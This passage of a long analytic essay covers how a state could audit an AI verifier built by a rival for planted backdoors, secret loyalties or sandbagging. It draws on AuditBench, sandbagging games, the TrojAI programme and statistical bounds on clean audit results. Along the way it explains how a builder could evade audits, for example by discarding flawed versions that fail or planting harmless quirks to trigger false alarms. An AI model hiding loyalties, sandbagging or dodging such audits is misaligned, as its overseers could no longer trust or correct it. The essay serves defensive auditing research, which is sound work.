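Of the 14 behaviours, the one Sheshadri and colleagues call Secret Loyalty is much closer than the rest to how a disloyal verifier would behave. The model subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests when it discusses policy, and it doesn't admit this if asked.

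Secret Loyalty was one of the behaviours that chat alone often failed to bring out, and an agent can't identify a preference that never appears. The researchers had also refined their tools on six behaviours, including Secret Loyalty, before the main test, so any success the tools had with it is weaker evidence about whether they would help find a loyalty that is new to the auditors.

A model with "contextual optimism" resembles the verifier in another way, because it gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the agent used the batch tool to make the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified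 the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on demonstrations. Both models had the weaker training against confession.

B could try this on the verifier by having it write the kind of data-centre records it would normally receive. If an odd string kept appearing in the names of A's jobs in these invented records, that string would be a candidate for the trigger. The method depends on the model having learned to predict the records as well as its own replies. Otherwise, the string might not appear.

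A narrower loyalty is harder to find. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) planted one in models of several sizes and tried five black-box techniques, with 30 completions for each combination of technique and model. The researchers checked every apparent success by hand. The techniques detected nothing unless the auditors knew the principal, the party that the model favoured, even if they knew the condition that activated the loyalty. Knowing the principal improved detection modestly.

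Scores from automated audits with Petri did not consistently separate the loyal versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from the clean ones, but people who read and marked the transcripts found a difference.

Unlike those auditors, B already suspects that A is the principal, so the modest improvement is more relevant to B than the zeros. But if an insider or a third state had planted the loyalty, B would not know whose interests to test for, and would be in the same position as the auditors who found nothing.

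### Ten guesses and no sound models

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the results contain no false positive rate, which is the share of sound models that the agent would wrongly flag. The scoring also makes this rate hard to infer. The agent always makes ten guesses and is not penalised for wrong ones. A run with one correct guess counts as a complete success even if the other nine describe behaviours the model does not have.

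The same agent would also make ten guesses about a sound model, and they could all be wrong. An agent that always listed flattery as a guess would be counted as correct on every flattering model without investigating anything. The researchers could identify the correct guess because they had planted the behaviour. B would have ten guesses about A's verifier and would not know which, if any, were correct.

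The test would have been fairer if it had included some models without planted behaviours, like the two in Bowman's game. Measuring a false positive rate would take many more such models.

A model can also have faults that nobody planted. The original Llama model has quirks of its own, so some guesses that counted as wrong may have been true. When Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts for such faults, they found that in about a fifth of them the model finished its own reply and then wrote a fake answer from the user. Many models did this, because of an error in the data for the more effective training against confession. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment.

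### Making a model describe itself

The highest success rate on AuditBench so far comes from a small add-on, called an adapter, that makes a model report what it has learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made hundreds of versions of one general model, each with a known behaviour, and trained a single adapter to make every version describe its own behaviour. When the adapter is attached to a new version of the same model, that version often describes its behaviour even when that behaviour was not in the adapter's training data.

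An agent with the adapter succeeded in 59 per cent of runs on AuditBench, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool in the same test. AuditBench's own corrected results show a 58.0 per cent success rate for its best tool, so the adapter's lead may be closer to one point. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a public replica of the model from the hidden-objective game. The replica's answers to 100 general questions disclosed 16 of its 52 habits, up from 2 without the adapter. None of the answers disclosed that it was trying to score highly with reward models, so an auditor who stopped there would have lost under the original game's rules.

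The adapter did better with nine models that complied with harmful requests only when the requests were encoded. It led to the right answer 57.8 per cent of the time on average, and at least once for seven of the nine models. Its outputs described the models' compliance with harmful requests but never mentioned the encoding. From a similar result for the verifier, B might learn that the model sometimes excuses violations, but not which string makes it do so.

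False alarms are the adapter's main weakness. It often reports behaviours that come from its own training examples rather than from the model being tested. In about 16 per cent of its responses on AuditBench models, it reported that the model was holding back on some task, though none of the models had learned to do so. The problem is especially bad when researchers apply the adapter to the general model they started from. B would want to test that kind of model to find out how many faults the adapter reports when there are none.

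B would also need a starting model free of the loyalty, as it would when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. Shenoy and colleagues tested adapters built from a model that already had the behaviour. For two behaviours, the rate of correct descriptions fell from 22 and 26 per cent to 8 and 10 per cent. The adapter still helped, since neither model's answers had revealed the behaviour without it.

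### How quickly a model learns to misbehave

A method from November 2026 addresses both the missing controls and the unknown trigger. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on blatant examples of the behaviour they suspect, but let the training change only a small fraction of the adjustable weights. A model that already has a hidden form of the behaviour tends to learn to show it openly sooner than a model that doesn't.

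Kane and colleagues began with five models that misbehaved only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review their replies, and paired each with a sound counterpart. Ten different attempts to elicit the misbehaviour produced it equally often in the flawed and the sound models, so an auditor could not have told them apart. When the researchers fine-tuned 5 per cent of the weights, all five flawed models showed the behaviour more strongly than their counterparts. The auditor did not need to know what triggered the behaviour.

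The fraction of weights that training can change has to be right. If it is too small, no model learns anything, and if training can change every weight, sound and flawed models learn almost equally well.

Kane and colleagues then tested the method on models with seven AuditBench behaviours, built on a smaller model, and it distinguished all seven from the clean original. Like an outside auditor's, their examples were related to the hidden behaviours but were not exact instances of them. For example, for the model sceptical of AI regulation, they used replies that dismissed safety checks and called for rapid deployment. They chose the seven partly because these models showed their behaviour clearly, and Secret Loyalty was not among them. They have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit, so it does not yet have a detection rate.

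B can compare how readily the verifier learns different behaviours, since it will not have a sound counterpart to compare the verifier with. Kane and colleagues made this comparison with their first five models, and four of them learned their own hidden behaviour much more readily than the behaviours hidden in the other four. B could fine-tune one copy of the verifier on reports that excuse violations by A, and another on reports that excuse the same violations by an uninvolved state. If the first copy learned much faster, B would have evidence of a hidden preference even without finding the trigger.

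A would have to let B retrain copies of the model, which requires much more access than asking it questions. A could also offer an innocent explanation for the result. A verifier trained mostly on text from A might learn to make excuses for A faster than for an unfamiliar state, even if nobody had planted anything.

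## When the builder is the one hiding something

In most alignment audits so far, developers have examined their own models. When Anthropic audits Claude, it gains nothing by deceiving its auditors, and if a result puzzles them, they can look up how the company trained the model. B's auditors would be examining a model whose builder may have planted a flaw and designed it to evade B's methods.

This makes published detection rates a poor guide. Suppose B's audit catches 95 per cent of flawed models. If A can run the same audit itself, it can discard the flawed versions that fail and hand over one of the few that pass. B then has almost no chance of catching that version, as long as the audit gives the same result the second time.

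A can also give the verifier harmless peculiarities, such as odd phrasing. B's auditors would have to investigate each one and might take it for a sign of disloyalty. If B made an accusation on that basis, A could show that the peculiarity was harmless, and other governments would take B's next accusation less seriously.

### Two sandbaggers among five models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest of this kind that the UK's AISI ran between two teams of three or four researchers. The red team prepared five models and chose the tests the models would take, which included coding problems, graduate-level science questions and hacking challenges. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, or performing below their true ability.

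Two of the five models were sandbaggers, which scored lower than they could unless their input contained a password. Their higher scores with the password showed that they had the ability. Cedar held back on many of the tests, and Oak only on the hacking challenges. The other three models, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were benign.

B has to worry about something close to sandbagging. A disloyal verifier that deliberately ignored A's split runs would look like one that was not very good at recognising them.

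In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could question the models, read their transcripts, train probes on their activations, and compare each model with a small one it knew to be sound. It classified one of the five models correctly. In the second phase, it had 80 more hours and could also fine-tune the models, and it classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get two or three right on average.

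| Model | What it was | Blue team's suspicion after phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

After phase one, the team wrote that it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities, because winning required at least 90 per cent suspicion of a sandbagger. But the team's ranking of the models was also wrong. It flagged one of the two sandbaggers and all three benign models, so a flagged model was, if anything, more likely to be benign.

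Five models are too few to estimate a detection rate, and Taylor and colleagues do not claim one. Their comparison with an earlier trial game is more informative. In that game the red team made only a token effort, and its benign models had no odd habits. A blue team with 40 person-hours caught one of the two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and cleared all three benign models. B should therefore be wary of an audit method that has been shown to work only on models whose makers barely tried to hide anything.

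### How harmless habits cause false alarms

Baobab used too many double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions. Maple occasionally switched to Greek, Chinese or Arabic while reasoning. The rules allowed such habits only if they left the benign models' scores almost unchanged.

An AI agent that read the transcripts for the blue team reported "strong evidence of sandbagging" in Baobab's science answers. It cited garbled arithmetic and the model's overall score of 49.9 per cent, which it thought was suspiciously close to half. An auditor who already suspects a model can interpret almost any score as evidence of sandbagging.

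The blue team's mistake about Yew was stranger, since Yew was in effect a copy of the small model they already knew to be sound. They expected it to be more capable, so when it repeated commands that had already failed, they thought it might be failing on purpose. B's expectations would likewise affect how it interpreted the verifier's mistakes. Ordinary mistakes would look like concealment if A had advertised the verifier as highly capable, and B would be more likely to miss real concealment if A had described it as a modest tool.

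Changing the models' instructions did not help much either. The blue team tried various prompts to see whether any would release hidden ability, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses. The irrelevant prompts sometimes raised benign models' scores as much as other prompts raised the sandbaggers' scores, and the team never found a principled way to tell a suspicious improvement from an innocent one.

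The best evidence in phase one came from the probes, which the team had trained to distinguish honest from dishonest statements. Cedar scored high on many of the tests, more consistently than any other model. But the probes also reacted to the double negatives and repeated options in Baobab and Oak. The blue team knew the cause but had no clean way to correct for it. Maple's scores looked high too, but only because the team had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations. The difference disappeared when the researchers used a larger and more varied set after the game.

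As a result, the blue team had a correct warning about Cedar and did not rely on it. A could get the same result without defeating B's probe if the probe gave so many false alarms that nobody trusted it. Taylor and colleagues also barred the red team from training its models to defeat white-box tools, but no such rule would bind a government.

After the game, when the researchers knew which models were sandbagging, they tried other methods. In one, they added random noise to the weights to try to disrupt the sandbagging. The best score under noise averaged 9 per cent higher than normal on tasks where a model was sandbagging, and 4 per cent higher on tasks where it performed well. That gap is probably too small and too inconsistent to support an accusation.

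Sparse autoencoders gave a similar result. They found features related to errors and refusals in both sandbaggers. But the red team had made both from an ordinary public model, and that model's most active feature during the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, although none of the tests involved a refusal. An auditor who saw this in A's verifier might well have suspected it of sandbagging.

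### What one correct demonstration can do

In phase two, the blue team fine-tuned copies of the models on a single correct answer to a question from the test, written by a more capable model. Cedar's scores then rose above the level they had reached with the password. The team ran out of time before trying this on Oak with a hacking challenge. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. The password had raised it by only 13 points, so the improvement from fine-tuning overstated how much of Oak's ability had been hidden.

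One demonstration restored full performance in both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved benign models too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so the blue team remained suspicious of it. The small trusted model gained 10 points on one set of reasoning problems. Most of the models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses, because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves.

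Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and they recommend that developers train their models in this way before testing them for dangerous abilities. This might appeal to B, because if a short round of training would correct the verifier, B could insist on it without establishing whether A had planted a weakness.

However, the training has to cover the right task. Oak's hacking score did not improve when the researchers trained it on reasoning or coding problems. If the verifier overlooked violations only when A's trigger was present, B could train it on hundreds of correct reports without changing that behaviour, unless some of the records happened to contain the trigger. The researchers also warn that models which hold back because of their own reasoning or goals may be harder to correct than these, which held back only because the red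 team trained them to.

The tests in the game also had clear answers, whereas the two states might not agree on what a correct report is. A might object that training on B's examples had made the verifier report violations where there were none.

### Evidence that a referee can follow

A referee scored how legible the blue team's evidence was, and every accusation of sandbagging needed at least 4 out of 7. A team that identified both sandbaggers from a pattern nobody else could interpret would therefore not have won outright.

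B would face a stricter version of this requirement, because its auditors would have to convince ministers who had never seen an activation vector, and then other governments whose support B wanted. The probe scores on Cedar were correct but hard to defend. Taylor and colleagues think that looking more closely at which words triggered the probes would have given the blue team more confidence, though probably not indisputable evidence.

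The referee in the game was a technical expert who had read the red team's account of its methods and knew which models were sandbagging. In a dispute over the verifier, A might be the only party that knew whether anything was hidden in it.

The rule applied only to accusations. The blue team could clear a model by rating its suspicion at 50 per cent or less, without justifying this to the referee. For certification, B would need legible evidence that the verifier was sound, which is harder to produce. After 160 hours, the blue team could have reported truthfully that it had found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts.

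An accusation would be easiest to support if B found the trigger, because anyone could then reproduce the failure. But A could still deny having planted the trigger.

### How much it helps to know the principal

The blue team at least knew what kind of fault it was looking for. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* measured how much such knowledge helps. The researchers used models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, each loyal to the same politician. When a user held extreme views that would benefit this politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently, in about 70 per cent of conversations. They did so in no more than 1 per cent of similar conversations about a different politician.

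The auditors worked at five levels of knowledge. At the first, they knew only that a model can have a hidden objective, and at the second, they knew that it can have a secret loyalty. At the third, they also knew the condition that activated the loyalty. At the fourth, they knew the principal but not the condition, and at the fifth, they knew both.

Across the first three levels, the five static techniques, which use prepared prompts, produced 450 replies from each model, and none revealed the model's loyalty. The table shows the share of replies that revealed it at the fourth level. Each figure is based on 30 replies.

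| Technique, with the principal known | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Supplying the first words of its answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Supplying the first words of its private reasoning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Having it continue raw text | 3% | 0% | 13% |
| Having it write the user's side as well | 10% | 0% | 7% |

B's position is better than these percentages suggest, because they are shares of replies and B would need only one or two clear admissions to start an investigation. The 17 per cent is 5 of 30 replies from the 7-billion-parameter model. The ordinary versions of the three models never revealed such a loyalty at any level, so an admission was good evidence. But the people who confirmed each admission knew exactly what the loyalty was.

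Automated audits with Petri were harder to interpret. When the auditors knew both the principal and the condition, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40 to 50 per cent of conversations with the three models. But the ordinary version of the smallest model seemed loyal in 70 per cent of its conversations, more often than the loyal version. Small models sometimes go along with whatever an extreme prompt suggests. B could make a similar mistake if it tested the verifier with records that strongly suggested an excuse for A.

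The researchers dealt with this by substituting other politicians. Given full knowledge of the condition, the static techniques brought out loyal behaviour in 18 per cent of the 7-billion-parameter model's replies about its real principal, and in 4 to 8 per cent of its replies about four others. B could compare A with four uninvolved states in the same way. With 500 possible conditions and 20 automated audits for each combination of condition and state, it would need 50,000 audits. A government could probably afford that, but the audits would work only if the right condition was on the list, and nobody can list every string that A might use as a trigger.

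Even the largest of these models is well below the size that a verifier would probably need. The researchers also didn't use white-box tests, which they think may work better. The loyal behaviour was blatant once it appeared, unlike an omission from a report.

### Looking for the loyalty in the training data

The study had more success with the data than with the finished models. The researchers mixed the examples that taught the loyalty into ordinary conversations, making up about an eighth, a sixteenth or a thirty-second of the total. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each mixture and rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5.

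The monitor gave its highest rating to 7 conversations from the first mixture, 5 from the second and 3 from the third. Of these, 5, 3 and 1 were planted examples. A random hundred conversations from each mixture would contain about 12, 6 and 3 planted examples, so the monitor probably caught between a third and a half of them. Static questioning did worse on the models trained on these mixtures. Even when the auditors knew the principal, no technique exposed the loyalty in more than one reply in 30.

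Suppose planted examples made up one in a thousand of the verifier's training documents, and B screened 10,000 documents with the detection and false-alarm rates found for the third mixture. About ten would be planted, and B would catch about three. The chance of missing all ten would be (2/3)¹⁰, or about 2 per cent. B's staff would also have to read about 200 harmless documents that the monitor had flagged. These figures are rough because the rates come from a handful of examples, but they suggest that screening could be worthwhile even when planted examples are rare.

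The verifier's data would probably be harder to screen than the study's. The study's examples encouraged extreme and harmful acts, which a monitor can recognise without knowing anything about the politician. An example that taught a verifier to favour A might be a routine inspection report that cleared one of A's jobs, and the monitor would have to work out that the job should not have passed. The researchers also warn that a more sophisticated attacker might evade such screening. B could screen only the records that A chose to show it.

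### The American search for trojans

The United States has already paid for a long attempt to solve part of B's problem. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. "Trojan" is the programme's word for a backdoor. TrojAI's researchers assumed that an organisation had received a finished model from an outside supplier and could not inspect how the supplier had trained it, which is roughly B's position.

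The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, ran the tests. Its staff and their partners trained more than 19,000 models, about half of them with trojans. In each round of the competition, they gave some of the models to the research teams and kept the rest secret. The teams submitted detection software, and NIST used isolated machines without internet access to run it on the secret models, a method called sequestered testing.

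The test models were secret, so the teams couldn't inspect them by hand or fit their software to them directly. But a team could submit a new version about every 12 hours and see its score, which let it gradually adapt its detector to models it never saw. In many rounds, NIST held back a further set of models to check for this. Similarly, a builder who can repeatedly test a model against B's audit could gradually adapt the model to pass it.

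The rounds became much smaller when they reached large language models.

| Round | Type of model | Given to the teams | Kept secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | 1,000 | 200 |
| March 2021 | Classifiers of the sentiment of a text | 1,656 | 1,008 |
| April 2024 | Language models | 12 | 12 |
| October 2024 | Language models tuned to follow instructions | 11 | 136 |

If half of the 12 secret models in the April 2024 round had trojans, a detector that caught all six could still have a true detection rate as low as 61 per cent, because a detector with that rate would catch all six about one time in twenty. The organisers also released fewer examples so that the teams would develop methods that did not depend on a large supply of known trojans, which B would also lack.

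The organisers first scored each detector on the probability it gave that a model had a trojan, with severe penalties for confident mistakes. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, and some avoided extreme values to limit the penalties. The programme later switched to a score that reflects only how well a detector ranks models with trojans above clean ones. A good ranking helps a buyer choose among a hundred models, but B has only one verifier and needs a probability that it is sound.

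### Searching the weights and searching for the trigger

The teams developed two main methods. In the first, weight analysis, a team looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It calculates simple properties of each layer, such as the average and the largest weight, and trains a classifier on models it knows are clean or have a trojan. This is fast and works best on small models when the team has plenty of examples to compare. Reese and colleagues report that it is much less effective on large, complex models, where a trojan's traces are too faint to stand out.

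It also works better when the auditors have the model that the suspect one was fine-tuned from, which is another reason for B to want a verifier built from a public model.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the misbehaviour. For an image classifier, the auditor looks for a small change *δ* that makes the model give a wrong answer *t* on many different pictures *x*. One way to do this is to minimise

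−log *P*(*t* | *x* + *δ*) + *λ*‖*δ*‖,

averaged over the pictures. The first term is small when the change produces the wrong answer reliably, and the second keeps the change small. If a tiny patch can turn almost any picture into the same wrong answer, the patch may be a trigger. Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew, though it needs a lot of computing power.

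For the verifier, B would look for a string that changes "violation" to "permitted" in the reports on many different jobs. This is harder than with pictures, because an auditor can make a pixel slightly redder and see whether that helps, but cannot change a word by a small amount. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible strings of five tokens. Trying them all at a billion a second would take about 300 million years. Practical methods take shortcuts that can miss the trigger.

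Trigger inversion could give B evidence that a referee can follow, though recovered triggers are often hard to recognise. One TrojAI group used image-generating AI to turn these triggers into clearer pictures and entered the results in a 2024 competition. 100 people tried to identify each trigger from eight options, and the group's pictures had the second-highest recognition rate. B would have less trouble with text triggers, since it could show people the string.

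### Trojans that nobody planted

False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI. A classifier that keeps confusing two kinds of traffic sign because it was badly trained looks much like one that does so because of a trojan. The organisers tried to make all their models accurate so that detectors would not just pick out the inaccurate ones, but the teams still had to build filters for ordinary errors.

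Some of these errors behave like trojans. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Anyone who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it as if someone had planted it. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans and conclude that they make the distinction between a flawed model and an attacked one less clear.

This gives A a plausible defence. Suppose B finds that the verifier clears any job with "calibration" in its name. A could say that the model learned this by accident because nearly all the calibration jobs in its training data were harmless. B might have no way to disprove this. The agreement would therefore need to disqualify a verifier for having such a weakness, whatever the cause. Once A knew about an accidental weakness, it could use it as easily as a planted one.

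### The verdict on language models

Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis". They argue that traditional detection methods are "obsolete and computationally infeasible" because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can depend on an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. If the trigger were the general subject of A's military research, for example, B might have no fixed string to find.

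The verdict is broad for the amount of testing behind it. The programme's language models had at most 9 billion parameters, and its rounds ended in 2024, before researchers introduced activation oracles or natural language autoencoders. The verdict applies more to weight analysis and trigger inversion than to those newer tools, which haven't yet been tested in a competition of this kind.

One experiment in the same report had better results. Researchers built linear probes for 40 of the models trained for the April 2024 round, to recognise when a trojan was active. They measured how often a probe scored a random input that had set off the trojan higher than a random one that had not. With the best layer for each trojan, the average was 93.5 per cent. It was 99.8 per cent for trojans trained to respond immediately after the trigger, and 86.5 per cent for those trained to respond at any later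 point.

The researchers had trained these probes on examples containing the trigger, and they identified the best layer only after seeing the results. B would have neither advantage. If B already knew the trigger, a probe like this might help to monitor the verifier in use, but B would then already have enough evidence to reject the model. In another experiment, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a question-answering model and could not establish that any of the features represented the trojan, even though they knew its trigger, the word "playfully".

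The programme also tested whether teams could repair a model without first proving that it had a trojan. It scored the repairs by what it called fidelity:

fidelity = (*S*₀ − *S*₁)/*S*₀ × *M*₁/*M*₀.

*S* is the share of triggered inputs on which the trojan works, and *M* is the model's score on a test of general knowledge. The labels 0 and 1 mark the values before and after the repair. A perfect repair scores 1. In a late-2024 snapshot of the results for language models, the best entry scored 0.52. For example, a repair would get that score if it made the trojan fail 58 per cent of the time and lowered the model's general-knowledge score by a tenth.

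Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as an unsolved problem. The single demonstration that restored both sandbaggers looks more hopeful, but its blue team knew which task it wanted the models to perform better. TrojAI's teams had to remove a behaviour without knowing what triggered it, as B would. If a repair of that quality left the verifier hiding 42 per cent of the violations that carried A's trigger, A could still expect to benefit from cheating whenever the gain from an undetected violation was more than about 1.4 times the loss from a detected one.

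## What a clean audit result proves

Suppose B's auditors apply the best of these methods to the verifier and find nothing wrong. The verifier may still have a flaw they missed. How much the result should reassure B depends on how likely B thought a flaw was beforehand, how often the audit catches flawed models and how often it wrongly flags sound ones.

### From a detection rate to a level of confidence

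If 500 of 1,000 verifiers are flawed, an audit that catches 58 per cent of flawed verifiers will pass 210 of them. If it never flags a sound verifier, it will also pass the other 500. Of the 710 verifiers with a clean result, 210 are flawed, or about 30 per cent.

More generally, let *r* be the probability, in B's view before the audit, that the verifier is flawed. This is 1 − *q*, where *q* is B's confidence that the verifier is sound. Let *d* be the audit's detection rate and *f* its false positive rate. A flawed model gets a clean result with probability 1 − *d*, and a sound one with probability 1 − *f*. After a clean result, the probability that the verifier is flawed is therefore

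*r*(1 − *d*) / [*r*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *f*)].

The table shows the chance of a flaw after a clean result, assuming no false positives. The 58 per cent is the success rate of the best tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tried on the 56 models in AuditBench. On the hardest class of those models, the tools averaged 22 per cent, which would leave a 44 per cent chance of a flaw. These rates are only illustrations, since nobody has measured how often an audit catches a disloyal verifier.

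| Detection rate | If B thought a flaw 10% likely | If 50% likely | If 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 8.0% | 44% | 88% |
| 58% | 4.5% | 30% | 79% |
| 87% | 1.4% | 12% | 54% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.3% |

For a clean result to lower the chance of a flaw from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, the audit must catch about 99 per cent of flawed models. Some agreements would require less confidence. If being cheated would harm B three times as much as a working agreement would benefit it, B needs 75 per cent confidence in the verifier, and an audit that catches two thirds of flawed models would be enough. The audit that catches 58 per cent would give B only 70 per cent confidence.

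B has no record of earlier verifiers from which to estimate *r*, so its officials will disagree about it. They would still disagree widely after a clean result from the 58 per cent audit. An official who first put the risk at 10 per cent would lower that estimate to 4.5 per cent, and one who began at 90 per cent would lower it to 79 per cent.

False positives make a clean result less informative. If the 58 per cent audit also flagged 30 per cent of sound models, a clean result would leave a 37.5 per cent chance of a flaw instead of 30 per cent. A clean result multiplies the odds of a flaw (the probability of a flaw divided by the probability of soundness) by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*), where *d* is the share of flawed models the audit flags and *f* is the share of sound models it flags. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two procedures that each expose 90 per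 cent of unsafe models. One also flags 10 per cent of safe models, and a single clean result from it divides the odds by nine. The other flags 85 per cent of safe models, and five clean results in a row divide the odds by only about 7.6.

The first phase of the British sandbagging game is an extreme case, with *d* at 50 per cent and *f* at 100 per cent. Under the formula, a clean result at those rates means that the model is certain to be flawed, and Cedar, the only model the blue team cleared, was indeed a sandbagger. Five models are too few to give reliable rates, but an audit that detects half of the flawed models can evidently be worse than no audit.

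### Repeating the audit

B could repeat the audit. If each run had an independent 58 per cent chance of catching a flawed verifier, five runs would all miss the flaw with probability 0.42⁵, or 1.3 per cent. If B initially thought the verifier was as likely to be flawed as not, five clean runs would lower its estimate of the chance of a flaw from 50 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

But a 58 per cent detection rate could also mean that the method always finds the same 58 per cent of flaws and always misses the rest. In that case the first run finds everything the method can find, and the next four add nothing. The chance of a flaw would stay at 30 per cent however often B repeated the audit.

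The AuditBench results lie between these extremes. Using chat alone, the agent identified the models' concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but their habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. At those rates, all five runs in a set of five would almost never miss the concern for animals but would miss the deference 21 per cent of the time, an average of about 11 per cent across the two behaviours. Calculating from the agent's average success rate of 60 per cent instead gives a miss rate of about 1 per cent, roughly a tenth of the correct figure.

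Adding a second method can help more than repeating the first. With transcripts from Petri, the agent identified the deference in 41 runs and the concern for animals in 37. Averaged over the two behaviours, two runs with chat alone would miss about 27 per cent of the time, while one run with chat and one with Petri would miss about 15 per cent.

This works only if the two methods have different blind spots, and B may not know whether they do. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives limits that hold either way. The probability that two checks both fail is at most the smaller of their individual failure probabilities, and at least their sum minus one. If two audits each miss 42 per cent of flaws, together they might miss anything from none to 42 per cent, and a cautious B would assume 42 per cent.

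Blind spots also change which flaws B has to worry about. Suppose that before the audit B puts the chance of an accidental flaw at 30 per cent and the chance of a planted one at 20 per cent. If the audit catches 99 per cent of accidental flaws but only 20 per cent of planted ones, a clean result leaves a 25 per cent chance of a flaw. Planted flaws account for 98 per cent of that remaining chance, so even an audit that caught every accidental flaw would barely lower it.

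Repeating the audit also increases false alarms. If each run flags 10 per cent of sound models, five independent runs will flag 41 per cent of them at least once. B would need to set a rule for such cases before the first run, or A would accuse it of repeating the audit until a run flagged the model.

Auditors can also easily overcount their repetitions. Kaur points out that an expert who asks a model a hundred questions, choosing each based on the last answer, has run only one trial. A real repetition starts from the beginning with a different operator and no shared notes.

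### How many test models B would need

To use the updating formula, B has to know the detection rate, and the blind tests so far are too small to establish a high one. Sam Bowman caught all three saboteurs in Anthropic's game. A method that catches only 37 per cent of saboteurs would do the same about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so the result shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the detection rate is at least 37 per cent. He also cleared both benign models, but at the same confidence level the false positive rate could still be as high as 78 per cent.

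To show with the same confidence that an audit misses fewer than 1 per cent of flawed models, B would have to try it on 299 of them without a miss, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. If the audit missed one, B would need 473 in total.

AuditBench is far too small. Its 56 models include four for each of 14 behaviours, so they are not independent tests. If they were, a method that identified the behaviour of all 56 would have shown a detection rate of at least 95 per cent. If B counted each behaviour only once, a perfect score would establish a rate of at least 81 per cent.

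A government could afford to train 300 small variations on a model, but making them relevant is much harder. They would have to resemble the verifier in size and purpose, and their makers would have to hide the loyalties as carefully as A would, using many different methods. If one method were used to plant all 300 loyalties, the results would mostly show how well the audit works against that method. Kaur notes that the measured rate would also be too optimistic if the verifier recognised the audit as a test and the test models did not behave the same way.

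### Clean tests and rare failures

B can also test the verifier directly on staged cases and count its failures. If the verifier handles *n* random cases without a failure, B can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. This is because a verifier with failure rate *p* has a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of handling all *n* cases correctly, which equals 0.05 when *p* is roughly 3/*n*.

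In medicine this is known as the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators now require it when a drug trial records no cases of a given side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a trial with no such cases does not prove the drug harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

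After 3,000 clean tests, B could say that the verifier fails on fewer than one job in 1,000. But if the verifier examines 10,000 jobs a month, it could still fail on ten of them, which is as many as A uses to hide its forbidden run in the running example.

The tests also have to be independent. If B's staff wrote the 3,000 cases from 120 templates, with 25 variations each, the verifier's answers to cases from the same template would tend to agree. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases per template and *ρ* measures how closely their results agree. If *ρ* is only 0.1, the 3,000 tests count as about 880 independent ones, and B could rule out only failure rates above about 34 jobs a month. Kaur considers the correction approximate, but it shows why B should ask for more templates before more variations.

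A clean result is strong evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones. By Kaur's figures, a verifier that mishandled 1 per cent of cases would pass all of 520 random tests only 0.5 per cent of the time. One that mishandled one case in 10,000 would pass them all 95 per cent of the time. Kaur disagrees with critics who call safety tests nearly worthless, and argues that developers should work out in advance which claims a test of a given size can support.

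A related method covers failures that nobody thought to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the chance that the next case will reveal a new kind of failure. The bound holds no matter when the testers stop. The paper reports 1,000 simulated evaluations, each of 3,000 sessions drawn at random from a collection of 4,961. An older version of the idea gives a quick estimate of the same chance by dividing the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of tests. If B's 3,000 tests produced 30 such kinds, the next case would have roughly a 1 per cent chance of revealing a new one.

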